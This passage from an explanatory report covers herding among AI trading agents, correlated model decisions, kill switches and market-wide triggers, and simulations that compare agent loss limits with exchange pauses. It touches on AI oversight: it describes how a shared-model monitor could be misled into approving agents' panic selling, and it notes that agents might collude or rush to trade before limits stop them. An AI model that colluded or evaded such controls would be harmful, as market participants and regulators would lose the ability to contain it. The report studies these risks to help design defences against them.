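Now suppose the market has 800 agents and nothing else has changed. Under the cap of 13 shares per agent, they can sell 10,400 shares in a round. Buyers take 900 of those, and the other 9,500 lower the price by 9.5 points. Each agent then wants to sell 28 shares but may sell only 13, so the price drops another 9.5 points in every round and reaches zero after ten.

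A cap of 2 shares is still too loose. The agents sell 1,600 shares and the price falls by 0.7 points, which makes each agent want to sell 2.1 shares, so the next round is the same. The largest whole-share cap that works is 1. The agents can then sell only 800 shares a round, fewer than the buyers want, and the fall stops at once.

It might seem that twice as many agents would need a cap half the size, about 6 shares. They need a much smaller one because the doubling also strengthens the loop. A fall of one point used to bring sales worth 1.2 points, before buyers absorbed some of them, and now brings sales worth 2.4. With this market's numbers, a cap of q shares stops a growing fall among N agents only if:

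q < 2.7 / (0.003N − 1)

| Number of agents | Largest whole-share cap that stops the fall | Total sales the cap allows per round |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | No cap needed | No limit |
| 400 | 13 | 5,200 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 600 | 3 | 1,800 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 |
| 1,250 | None works | 0 |

The market needs no cap with 390 agents, but with 1,250 no whole-share cap on each agent would help. The safe total also shrinks as agents are added, so replacing the individual caps with one shared cap would not be enough by itself. A shared cap of 5,200 shares a round is safe with 400 agents, but 800 agents would use all of it in every round and the price would keep falling. The only total that is safe for any number of agents is the 900 shares that buyers will take, and nobody knows that number in advance.

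More agents might also bring more buyers, but the largest safe cap is still only 3 if the number of shares buyers want doubles along with the number of agents.

The operator of a single agent would not notice any of this, because the agent's cap and trading rule are the same in both markets. The number of agents could also grow quickly. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that agents may be copies of one model. They warn that if connecting agents to one another becomes almost effortless, the agent economy could grow faster than the infrastructure meant to keep it safe. Even a count of agents can be misleading, because one owner can split an action across several orders or accounts.

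Restricting agents one at a time already seems to be common in British finance. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 46% of respondents had deployed agents that could act within set restrictions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Fewer had agents with conditional autonomy (22%) or broad autonomy (2%). These figures count firms, so they don't show how many agents there are or how often those agents act together.

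### How many independent agents there really are

All 800 agents in the example sell whenever the price falls. If 400 of them did nothing instead, the market would behave like the original one, and a cap of 13 would work again. If those 400 each bought one share a round, buyers would take 1,300 shares and the fall would die out without a cap. How alike the agents are can therefore matter more than the size of the cap.

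A common measure of this is the correlation between two agents' decisions, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when the decisions are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. If every pair of N agents has the same correlation, the effective number of independent agents is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's decision has variance σ², the average of N independent decisions has variance σ²/N, because differences between them partly cancel out. When the decisions are correlated, less cancels out, and the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The effective number is the number of independent agents whose average decision would have the same variance.

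If the correlation between agents (ρ) is only 0.1, 400 agents are equivalent to 9.8 independent ones, and 800 are equivalent to 9.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here, however many agents join. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Suppose each of the 800 agents is as likely to buy as to sell in a quiet round, and its orders have a standard deviation of 10 shares. If the agents decide independently, most purchases and sales cancel, and the net total has a standard deviation of about 280 shares. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents' orders, it is about 2,500. If the totals follow a bell curve, net sales would exceed other buyers' demand of 900 shares in fewer than one in a thousand rounds when agents decide independently, but in more than a third of rounds with the correlation.

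A size limit on each order guarantees only that total sales cannot exceed the number of agents times the limit. Independent agents almost never come near that maximum, but agents that react to the same signal can reach it in a single round.

The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, though agents built on the same model with the same instructions are probably more alike than others. It also treats the correlation as fixed, but agents whose price estimates differ all week may still sell together once their stop-losses trigger. A correlation measured in calm conditions could therefore be much lower than the correlation in a panic.

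### Whether AI models decide alike

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven language models each responded to the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between a share's price and its fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views.

Some agreement between models is desirable. If a share is too cheap, sensible traders should all buy it, and their buying corrects the price. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line for each model to predict its trades from the gap between price and value, then compared only the differences between the actual and predicted trades. These differences were more strongly correlated between models with higher capability scores. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation.

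If this holds more widely, telling firms to buy their models from different companies would do little to make the agents independent. The models also had what the paper calls a risk floor. In the formula above, the variance of the average falls towards ρσ², not zero, as agents are added, so adding models cannot reduce the risk below that level.

The evidence is still thin, because seven models make only 21 pairs and a real effect of sharing a provider could easily go undetected. The straight line may also leave some sensible behaviour unexplained. If every good model ignored small gaps and traded heavily on large ones, a straight line would fit them all badly in the same way, so the models would look correlated even though they were correcting prices.

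Agents can also become alike by reading the same documents. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested how closely language models follow stock analysts by giving the models analysts' reports with and without the analyst's rating. It used a herding score to measure each model's agreement with the analyst. Without the rating, proprietary models such as GPT-5 and the Claude models had average scores from the mid-80s to the low 90s. Open-source models scored lower and varied more. Yi-1.5-9b-Chat, for example, averaged 69.7%. With the rating, many models of both kinds averaged above 90%.

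If the score is the share of reports on which a model matches the analyst, two models that each score 90% on the same reports must agree with each other on at least 80% of them. If both score 70%, they must agree on only 40%. A popular analyst who changes a rating could therefore influence many agents at once, whichever company made them.

An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists seems to suggest the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 laboratory study with four AI models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Participants traded an asset without knowing its value. Each received a private signal about the value and could also take earlier trading into account. Herding here means ignoring the private signal to follow the trend. The models were two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's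 Nova Pro.

| | AI models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private signal | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that set the private signal aside because of others' trades | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did set their own signals aside, they tended to trade against the trend. They would have earned more by relying less on their private signals, since other people's trades can contain useful information. Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance on how to maximise profit, as a bank might before using them to trade. With this guidance, the models followed others when doing so was profitable, though they still tended to avoid herding.

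These results do not contradict the other two studies, because agents' trades can be correlated even if the agents do not herd. The agents in the laboratory had private signals, and an agent that trusts its own signal makes the group more diverse if the signals differ. Agents in a real market may all read the same news and run on the same model, so each could ignore the others and still make the same trade. Hansen and Lee acknowledge the concern that firms will rely on similar models but leave it outside their study.

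In one of Hansen and Lee's further tests, the models failed together. The original experiment used neutral colours for the private signals. When they used green for a signal that the asset was probably valuable and red for the opposite, the results hardly changed. But when they swapped the colours, so that red was good news, the models made very few rational decisions. These results are averages over four models from three companies, so most of the models must have gone wrong on the same unfamiliar labels.

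The four models are also old, and if models do become more alike as they become more capable, newer ones may be more correlated. Language models seem less likely than people to copy a crowd, but they may act alike even without copying, because they share data, training methods and mistakes. None of the three experiments measures how correlated agents are during an actual market fall.

### Triggers that cover the whole market

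If limits on single agents cannot control the total, the obvious alternative is a trigger that responds to the agents' combined actions. Central banks began to discuss this publicly in 2026, but they have developed their concerns further than their proposals.

In a November speech, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways. A shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt markets, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. He also said that few traders yet used generative AI to trade autonomously. The Fed had just found that 87% of the contacts it surveyed saw AI as a risk to the financial system. But Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists their worries as cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI earnings,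 so the figure is weak evidence of concern about herding.

The Bank of England has gone furthest towards a circuit breaker for AI. In April it told Parliament that it was testing whether AI agents would herd and amplify selloffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In a June speech, *Agents of change*, its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), argued that it is no longer enough to ask whether each firm uses its models well, and that the financial system must also be able to "observe and contain" what the models do. She raised the option of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation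 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

Breeden did not say what would trigger such a stop. In a stock market, the price or an index could trigger it, and exchanges already measure both. That would make the AI circuit breaker much like the existing market-wide halt, which stops both people and agents. To stop only the agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them, and the stop would also halt any agents that were buying.

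The trigger for stopping trading should depend on the outcome, not on whether a model is "faulty". According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, concluded in November that autonomous agents could put pressure on markets and banks even when each one works as intended. None of the 800 agents in the invented market has a fault, so if the authorities had to find a faulty model before they could stop trading, the price could fall to zero while they searched.

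Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. In the invented market, this might mean agents that sell less in response to each fall. If each of the 800 agents sold 1.5 shares per percentage point instead of 3, the largest safe cap would rise from 1 share to 6. An operator has little reason to make that change alone, because its agent would keep more shares while the others sold.

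To choose sensible rules, regulators need to know how correlated agents' decisions are and what makes them more so. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a plan to study this in a simulated market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building the simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The three institutions will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones built on language models, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken the correlation.

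Project Logos, which is still under way, could produce the kind of estimate that the formula for the effective number requires. In a simulation, the central banks can record every agent's decision and run the same shock again with different models or instructions. They cannot see this much of a real market, where firms keep their agents' instructions private. An estimate from the simulation will therefore be useful only to the extent that the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use.

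The Bank of England's concern has widened. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the interactions among them. It added that common technologies and providers were deepening the links across the financial system.

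### Where there is no price to watch

An exchange can respond to a share's price without knowing how many agents there are or who owns them. Outside markets, there is no shared price to trigger a limit, so someone has to choose another quantity and be able to measure it.

Bank deposits are a fairly easy case. EconoTimes reports that Barr also warned of agents that detect a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move their owners' money automatically. A bank can see how much money is leaving it, whatever the cause, and could slow transfers once the outflow passes a threshold. It cannot see withdrawals from other banks, but a central bank could add them up if every bank reported them fast enough. What happened to money-market funds in March 2020 also suggests that depositors might withdraw sooner if they expect the outflow to reach the threshold.

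It is harder when agents work for many organisations and do many different things. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divide such systems into three tiers according to who governs the agents:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent, so it can count all their actions and stop them all.
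- **Federated governance.** Several organisations use agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. No member controls the whole system, but the members could give the operator of that environment the right to measure the total and impose a halt.
- **Open environments.** Agents deal with one another over public infrastructure without a central authority. Reid and colleagues expect failures at the scale of the whole population here, and the controls are largely beyond the reach of any one organisation.

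A population-wide trigger is therefore easiest to build when one company runs all 800 agents, but that company needs it least because it can change the agents' instructions. The trigger is harder to build on the open internet, where the number of agents may be growing fastest, because nobody can count them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. The agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check outputs such as payments before they affected the real world. The market's rules would be designed to prevent runaway dynamics. The market's operator would have the missing signal, because it could see every transaction, as well as prices if the agents paid one another for services. The proposal's weakness is that agents are often useful because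 they can act outside such a market, for example by renting real servers during a real surge in orders.

The paper also suggests monitoring a whole network of agents by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete together, and by mapping which agents interact to find stable clusters with heavy communication. Tomašev and colleagues designed these measures to reveal whether a network had become far more capable than any of its members, which is a different danger from panic. The measures would probably miss many panics, because agents that all react to the same news need not communicate with one another. In the invented market, the agents send each other no messages during the fall, so a map of their communication would be blank.

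| Setting | What someone could measure | Who could measure it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | Price or index | Exchanges | Whether the fall is justified |
| Bank deposits | Money leaving the bank | The bank, or a central bank with fast reports | For a single bank, runs on other banks |
| Cloud servers | Total requests from all customers | The supplier | Requests to other suppliers |
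| One company's agents | All their actions | The company | What other companies' agents do |
| Controlled agent market | Transactions, prices and communication | The market's operator | Anything outside the market |
| Open internet | Fragments of the activity | No single organisation | Most of the activity |

An operator who does see every agent could use a simple trigger based on how many take the same action in the same minute. Suppose each of 800 agents cancels an order with a supplier in 5% of minutes, so an average of 40 cancel each minute. If they decide independently, the number has a standard deviation of about 6, and a trigger set at 80 would almost never go off by accident. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 55, and the same trigger would go off regularly on ordinary days. The operator has to measure the correlation before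 choosing the threshold, and measure it again whenever many of the agents switch to a new model.

Monitoring can have the same weakness as the agents. Tomašev and colleagues rely on four layers of defence: market design, safeguards in each agent, monitoring and regulation. They expect the combination to be robust if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. But if the monitoring system runs on the same language model as the agents, a misleading document could cause the agents to panic and also cause the monitor to classify their actions as justified.

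## A test with AI traders: agent limits against an exchange pause

Unlike the agents in the invented market, a language model has no fixed selling rule, so the only way to learn how it reacts to a falling price is to test it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recorded what three language models did with a holding of shares. They then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same choices, and compared limits on those agents with the pause that US exchanges use.

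Before the experiment, they reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents built on language models, and none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to answer. Seven designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a stop-loss or a holding limit outside the model. The designs are research prototypes that cannot place orders by themselves, and a broker that connected one to a US exchange would still have to apply the controls in Rule 15c3-5. The experiment shows what could go wrong if limits like these were missing.

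### What the models did with 300 shares

The three models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each received the same 108 market descriptions three times. Each description gave a stock, its recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and the model had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold.

The descriptions covered three large US companies and used nine different price changes for the previous five minutes, ranging from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. In half of the descriptions the investor had just bought the shares, and in the other half the investor was already down 3%. Half also included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

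With that headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without it, the models behaved very differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the investor was already losing money. Gemini bought after a fall in up to 67% of cases if the shares were new, but sold in up to a third of cases if the investor was down 3%.

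Wang and Saxena turned these answers into probabilities. Given the last five minutes of prices and its own profit or loss, a simulated agent buys or sells as often as the model did in that situation. Most runs therefore involve no language model. As a check, they had Luna decide live for every agent during the ten minutes after a headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same number as with the recorded answers.

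### The simulated market

The market trades one share for an hour, in steps of one second. The share's true value is $100. Each second:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

Here λ is the price impact, which starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold when the last minute has been volatile. This reflects the crash of May 2010, when buyers and sellers became scarcer as prices swung. Value traders, who know what the share is worth, make up the other side of the market. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

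This makes it easy to estimate how far a steady seller can push the price. It stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and decides once every 240 seconds. That is roughly the time Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 designs, in its fastest configuration. The agents take turns, so all of them decide once within any 240 seconds. An agent that sells will sell all its shares in one order.

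Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

- **Fake headline.** The false report of an investigation reaches nearly every agent. In a market without agents, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.
- **Slow sale.** An outside seller disposes of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula predicts a fall of $2.50, and without agents the price fell 2.6%.
- **Outside crash.** A seller disposes of 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second, and the price falls 9.2% before recovering within minutes. The size is similar to the crash of May 2010.

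Wang and Saxena tested four rules against these shocks. An **order freeze** stops all agents from placing new orders for ten minutes if the price drops by more than three standard deviations within 60 seconds, which is about 20 cents judging by the noise in the model. **Loss and holding limits** stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% and from holding more than 300 shares. Under a **second-source rule**, agents ignore a headline until another source confirms it. These three rules work without calling the language model. The fourth rule is LULD, the moving 5% band with a five-minute pause.

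### Results with 400 agents

With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average of the deepest falls over 50 runs was as follows:

| Rule | Fake headline | Slow sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no rule | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss and holding limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
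| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Without any rule, agents reacting to a headline that should hardly have mattered could cause a crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5%. Crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. That number is about 1% of the agent accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but to have the same effect, those accounts would all have to hold the same share and decide in the same way.

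In the outside crash, the agents nearly doubled a fall that someone else had started. They sold 66% of their investors' shares at least 5% below true value, and those investors ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had done nothing.

This amplification depends heavily on the model. Gemini's agents deepened the outside crash only to 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect because they ignore prices. Each probability was also estimated from just nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the 17.3% figure stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases, so it is fairly reliable. The result for the slow sale is much less certain. With 800 Gemini agents, the sale became a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the sample.

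The loss limit brought the outside crash back to 9.2% because agents that had lost 3% could no longer sell. It was less effective after the fake headline, when agents sold while the price was still close to $100, before any of them had lost 3%. The market still crashed in 6% of those runs.

The holding limit had almost no effect, because a cap on holdings cannot prevent a sale. When Wang and Saxena doubled the limit to 600 shares, the depth of the falls changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

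In the invented market, the caps on order size had to shrink as the number of agents grew. The loss limit also avoids this weakness, because an agent's loss depends on the share's price, which all the agents' orders move together. The limit therefore responds to the combined effect of their orders, even though it applies to one agent at a time, and nobody has to count the agents.

The agent limit probably works so well here because all the agents seem to have started from a price of about $100, so a fall to $97 stops them all from selling. Wang and Saxena varied how many shares each agent held, but apparently not what it had paid. An agent whose investor bought at $60 would still have a large profit at $97 and could go on selling. Measuring losses from that morning's price would avoid this problem.

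The order freeze contained all three shocks. Together with the loss and holding limits, it kept the deepest fall within about one percentage point of the fall in a market without agents in each of 15 variations of the simulation. The second-source rule prevented the headline crash but did not contain the other two shocks, in which the agents reacted to prices. The rule also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of headline runs still crashed.

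### Why the exchange pause did not start

LULD triggered no pause in any of the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 and 400 agents. The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, slowly enough that the five-minute average falls with the price and lowers the band.

Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes:

| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Average of the last five minutes | Lower edge of the band |
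|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 1 | $98 | $99.80 | $94.81 |
| 2 | $96 | $99.20 | $94.24 |
| 3 | $94 | $98.20 | $93.29 |
| 4 | $92 | $96.80 | $91.96 |

The price falls 8%, coming within four cents of the band without touching it. Then the selling ends and the value traders push the price back up. In the simulation, the band may have held the price for a few seconds in some runs, since the average fall was 8.2% instead of 9.6%, but a pause starts only after 15 seconds at the band.

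The outside crash was fast enough to trigger about two pauses per run, which reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. The pauses did not bring the fall back to 9.2% because the agents' orders waited during each pause and reached the market afterwards.

Wang and Saxena conclude that LULD cannot replace limits on the agents, and in this market they are clearly right. But the result depends more on how sensitive each rule is than on who applies it. The order freeze reacts to a drop of about 0.2%, while LULD allows at least 5%. An exchange that paused a share after every 20-cent drop would presumably have caught all three shocks too, but nobody could trade normally on it. A freeze that applies only to agents can be that sensitive because everyone else goes on trading.

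The simulation also put the pause at a disadvantage. A pause is mainly meant to bring in new buyers, as the Tokyo pauses did, but the simulation has none, because the value traders' demand depends only on the price. On the other hand, Wang and Saxena describe their market as similar to that of a thinly traded stock. Most such stocks have a 10% band, which would have been even slower to act.

### Halting an agent or selling its shares

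In these tests, an agent that reached its 3% loss limit stopped trading and kept its shares. Many investors would instead use a stop-loss, which sells the shares at that point. Wang and Saxena also tested stop-losses, and with 400 agents, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs.

The two rules have the same threshold and trigger, but one takes 120,000 shares off the market and the other puts them up for sale. At a price of $97, the value traders buy 240 shares a second, fewer than the 300 a single agent sells. Each agent's sell order lowers the price by at least 12 cents, which pushes more agents past their thresholds. If all 400 agents sold within a few seconds, their orders would lower the price by about $48 at the normal price impact, and by more once volatility had raised that impact.

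The 50 runs that did not reach the threshold were probably those that combined the slow sale with Luna's agents. There were exactly 50 such runs, and because Luna's agents do not react to prices, the fall would have stopped at about 2.6%, just short of the threshold.

Adding the order freeze did not help, because the stop-losses acted on the broker's prices and bypassed it. In the outside crash, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the freeze.

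The collapse is this extreme partly because the agents are so alike. If they had paid different prices for their shares, their stop-losses would trigger at different points, and the value traders would have more time between waves of selling. In Mizuta and Yagi's simulation, where the triggers were scattered, stop-losses prolonged a fall of about 20% but did not halve the price. Scattered triggers would usually shrink the difference between halting and selling, but not remove it.

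### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges force sales in much the same way. Many customers put down only a small deposit to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains that the exchange closes a losing position before the trader owes more than the deposit covers. This liquidation works like a stop-loss that the trader cannot cancel. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes that crypto markets also lack the automatic trading halts common elsewhere.

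On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from that day's high, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and on one exchange a smaller coin called ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), and SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* reports that this affected at least 1.6 million accounts. Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* (2025) gives a much lower total of $9.89 billion, with 70% of it in 40 minutes.

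It would be natural to assume that each liquidation pushed the price down and caused the next, as in the simulated collapse. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tested this on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. He estimated the loop gain by multiplying two measurements:

loop gain = price fall per dollar of forced selling × forced selling per unit of price fall

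In the worst half hour, every $100 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.33%, which triggered roughly another $20 million of forced selling. The loop gain was therefore about 0.2, far below 1, the level above which each fall would trigger a larger one. On this evidence, most of the liquidations came from the original shock rather than from earlier liquidations.

One reason is that Hyperliquid's backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions directly, absorbed 63% of the forced selling and kept it off the market. In the worst minute, the exchange liquidated $641 million of positions, and only $64 million of that went to ordinary buyers. Garcia Seuma describes the backstop as a circuit breaker for the chain reaction. It is an alternative to freezing an agent or selling its shares, because the owner gets out of the position without adding to the sales that move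 the price.

Somebody still has to bear the loss. Hyperliquid also resorted to auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange closes winning traders' positions because nobody else will take over the losing ones. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that this affected about $2.05 billion of positions that day. Such closures across the industry hurt the market-makers who normally keep trading going, according to a report by the exchange BitMEX described in Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*. An emergency measure like this can therefore drive away the buyers that the market needs next.

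Garcia Seuma's low estimate of the loop gain covers only one exchange, Hyperliquid. Coins have roughly the same price everywhere, so liquidations on larger exchanges also lowered prices on Hyperliquid, and his estimate does not count that part of the loop. The loop could have been much stronger across all exchanges. He expects the loop gain to be higher on exchanges without a backstop, but has not measured it on any of them.

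The events of October 2025 therefore only partly support the simulated result. Forced selling was very large and very fast, but Bitcoin did not lose half its value. Bitcoin traders had different thresholds, and on at least one exchange most of the forced sales bypassed the market, whereas the simulated agents made all their sales directly into it.

### Smaller orders, faster decisions and different clocks

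Wang and Saxena also changed how the agents trade. These tests show what caps on the size and rate of orders might achieve.

After the headline, 200 agents sell about 56,000 shares within one decision cycle. If these sales were spread evenly, the rate would be 233 shares a second, and by the formula above the price should fall 2.9%. For 400 agents, the rate would be 467 shares a second and the fall 5.8%. The actual falls were larger because each agent sells 300 shares at once, and some of these orders arrive close together by chance.

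When each agent split its sale into four equal orders over the cycle, 200 agents never crashed the market. With single orders, they had crashed it in roughly 90% of runs. But 400 agents crashed it every time, even with split orders. This is because splitting smooths the sales but cannot bring the fall much below 2.9% for 200 agents or 5.8% for 400, and only a 2.9% fall is too small to count as a crash.

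Limiting each agent to one order a minute, of at most 75 shares, would force the same four-way split. Such limits could work well up to a certain number of agents and then fail, as they did in the invented market, but they still make a crash milder. In the outside crash with 400 agents, splitting each sale into four reduced the fall from 17.3% to 11.2%.

Faster decisions had the opposite effect:

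| Decision cycle of 400 DeepSeek agents | Slow sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% |

Faster agents can make a crash worse in this test, even though their prices are more up to date, because they sell the same number of shares in less time while the value traders buy no faster. With the order freeze and the loss and holding limits, the outside crash was no deeper than 9.2% even at 60 seconds.

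In all of these tests the agents share a cycle length, so they all react to a headline within about four minutes of one another, which real agents would not do. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, down from 100%. This was the largest improvement in the study without a limit or a different headline, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Mixing all three models, which makes the agents' decisions less correlated, also made the outside crash milder (12.8%) but did not prevent the headline crash.

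### False halts in calm hours

A freeze triggered by a drop of about 20 cents will sometimes start when there is no panic. In a calm market, one agent's sale of 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents, so two such sales in the same minute may be enough to trigger it.

In an hour without any shock, the order freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It stopped Gemini's agents 2.4 times because they trade more. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so Gemini's investors would be locked out for up to 24 minutes of every hour. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced these false freezes to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the loss and holding limits, this looser freeze still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall in the market without agents, so it seems the better choice.

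With all the limits in place, Gemini's agents traded less than half as much in a calm hour as they did without them. The holding limit caused the drop, not the freezes, because the agents already held 300 shares and couldn't buy more. With a holding limit of 600 shares, they traded as much as they did without limits.

Investors lose very little from false halts in this simulation, because the share is always worth $100 and an investor who waits ten minutes misses nothing. An agent that trades on real news, or has to raise cash by a deadline, would lose more.

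### What the simulated market leaves out

A frozen agent in this market has the same effect as no agent at all. Any rule that freezes the agents early enough will therefore reduce the fall to its size without agents, so the experiment mainly tests whether the rule acts in time. A limit on agents cannot make the fall any smaller than that. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' demand, the outside crash was 18.4% deep even without agents.

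The value traders are unusually dependable. They know exactly what the share is worth, never run out of money and buy more as the price falls. At $90 they would buy 48,000 shares a minute. On 24 August 2015, most of the usual orders near the current price disappeared from US share funds. The rising price impact captures part of this, and halving the value traders' demand captures a little more, but neither makes buyers leave out of fear. If buyers did leave this way, the price might still fall while all the agents were frozen.

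As in Mizuta and Yagi's simulation, the share's true value almost never changes, which favours any rule that stops a fall. Wang and Saxena ran one test in which the value dropped by 8%. Without limits, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than if they had held on. With the freeze and the loss and holding limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. This is encouraging, but the value traders knew the new value straight away and the bad news came only once. If a company's troubles grew worse over several hours, an investor whose agent had stopped at a 3% loss would still be exposed to the rest of the fall.

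The test also has only one stock, so a frozen agent cannot sell something else, as real investors may do when one market closes. The shocks are short relative to the freeze, which lasts as long as the slow sale and twice as long as the outside crash, so agents rarely return to a market still under pressure.

The most important gap for the magnet effect is that the agents did not know about the freeze or the loss limit. The descriptions given to the language models mentioned a cap of 600 shares but neither of these, so no agent could hurry to sell before being stopped. The good results for the loss limit therefore apply to agents unaware of it.

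### A loss breaker that never tripped

There is little evidence from agents in actual use. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 with real prices but pretend money. Each night it reviews its own trades and may change its trading rules. If the account falls too far below its peak, a loss breaker requires a person to approve those changes. The breaker does not sell anything or stop trading, and only a person can reset it. It was switched on for five weeks and never tripped, so Zhang calls it "untested by events".

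AllPath also uses stop-losses that sell. The example strategy supplied with its public code sells all the owner's Nvidia shares if the price drops below $170. AllPath's spending caps never block an agent from closing an option position, because Zhang considers a rule that could trap the owner in a position dangerous in itself. This is sensible for one investor, but if thousands of people copied the example without changing the number, their agents would all try to sell at $170, much like the 400 agents at $97.

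For several days during the deployment, four strategies that should have been live were still marked as drafts, so their stop-losses were inactive, although every screen showed them as normal. The owner eventually noticed, and AllPath now labels any strategy it is not monitoring.

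## Rate limits and pauses when agents react within seconds

Pauses are supposed to give people time to think, but this seems a weak argument for them if a fall ends before anyone can read a headline. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites evidence that extreme price moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds are about ten times as common as longer ones. People have a similar problem outside markets. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer chances to step in when AI agents fail.

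*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) simulates how a sudden fall in prices spreads between funds that own the same shares, and estimates how much time regulators would have to intervene. The results suggest that precautions set in advance may work better than reacting once a fall has begun. An automatic pause is one such precaution, and the best-known example lasted five seconds.

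### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

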